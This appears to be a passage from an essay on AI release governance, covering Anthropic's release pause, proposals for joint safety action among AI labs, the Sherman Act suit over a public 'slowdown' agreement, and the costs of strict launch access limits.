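The pause will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers, which is a less definite trigger than O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company waited long enough. The pause also does nothing about models already on sale.

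Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This suggests investors did not expect the delays to be very damaging, although one day's share price is weak evidence. Investors might have reacted differently to a smaller company with no strong model already on the market.

### Joint action and the antitrust suit

A joint rule is better than acting alone because a company that tightens by itself may lose customers to its rivals (the prisoner's dilemma described earlier). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that competitors share information through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed in 2023. They also propose a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a member's losses if it had to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules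 against free riders, and members might take more risks at launch because they were insured.

Competitors who agree to offer customers less may be breaking antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They allege that an illegal agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

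The plaintiffs object only to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. If the court accepts their argument, each company could still slow down and risk losing customers, but they could not agree to do it together.

The suit is about the pace of development, so it won't directly resolve whether companies may tighten safeguards together. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak is probably legally safer than agreeing to block the same requests on the same day, because each company still decides for itself how to respond.

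Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption. The head of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and antitrust protection at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also consider the request a ruse.

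Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department comments on a plan before companies carry it out. One preferred working through a standards organisation, as the web industry did when it set a common date for ending SHA-1 certificates.

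Another expert on the panel warned that regulators may not be allowed to weigh safety against a loss of competition. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Legislation would avoid this problem by imposing the same restriction on everyone. According to Johnson, Amodei has proposed letting a federal body decide when a pause is warranted.

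### The case against starting strict

All of these practices take effort, and the ones that limit access at launch also delay benefits. Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a strict launch delays medical research, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody will know who these patients were, and they are as scattered and silent as the people a safeguard protects, so Olson's argument about neglected groups applies to both.

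Strict access limits also shut out researchers, as Fable 5's independent evaluators found. Shevlane proposes letting academics run tests on a hosted model without giving them a copy. Anthropic has gone further and now gives evaluators at a few organisations, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. This should produce better evidence than outsiders could get from the public version. But Anthropic chooses who gets this access, and a critic it has never heard of may find a problem that its chosen evaluators miss.

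At present, the company selling the model usually decides who gets access. That gives a few firms considerable power over which scientists and businesses can use the best tools. Shevlane replies that companies could hand these decisions to others or governments could regulate them. Either would reduce the conflict of interest, though a government can abuse the power or use it to favour its own industry. Verification programmes that begin with established institutions in one country will leave out many capable people elsewhere.

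Competition limits how much a strict launch can achieve. If a rival offers the same capability freely three months later, the strict provider has delayed the harm by three months at most, and it may have lost customers who won't return. The replica of GPT-2 appeared only six months after OpenAI's announcement. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, partly because those practices attract recruits and customers, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that is already behind influences its rivals less and risks more by being stricter than they are.
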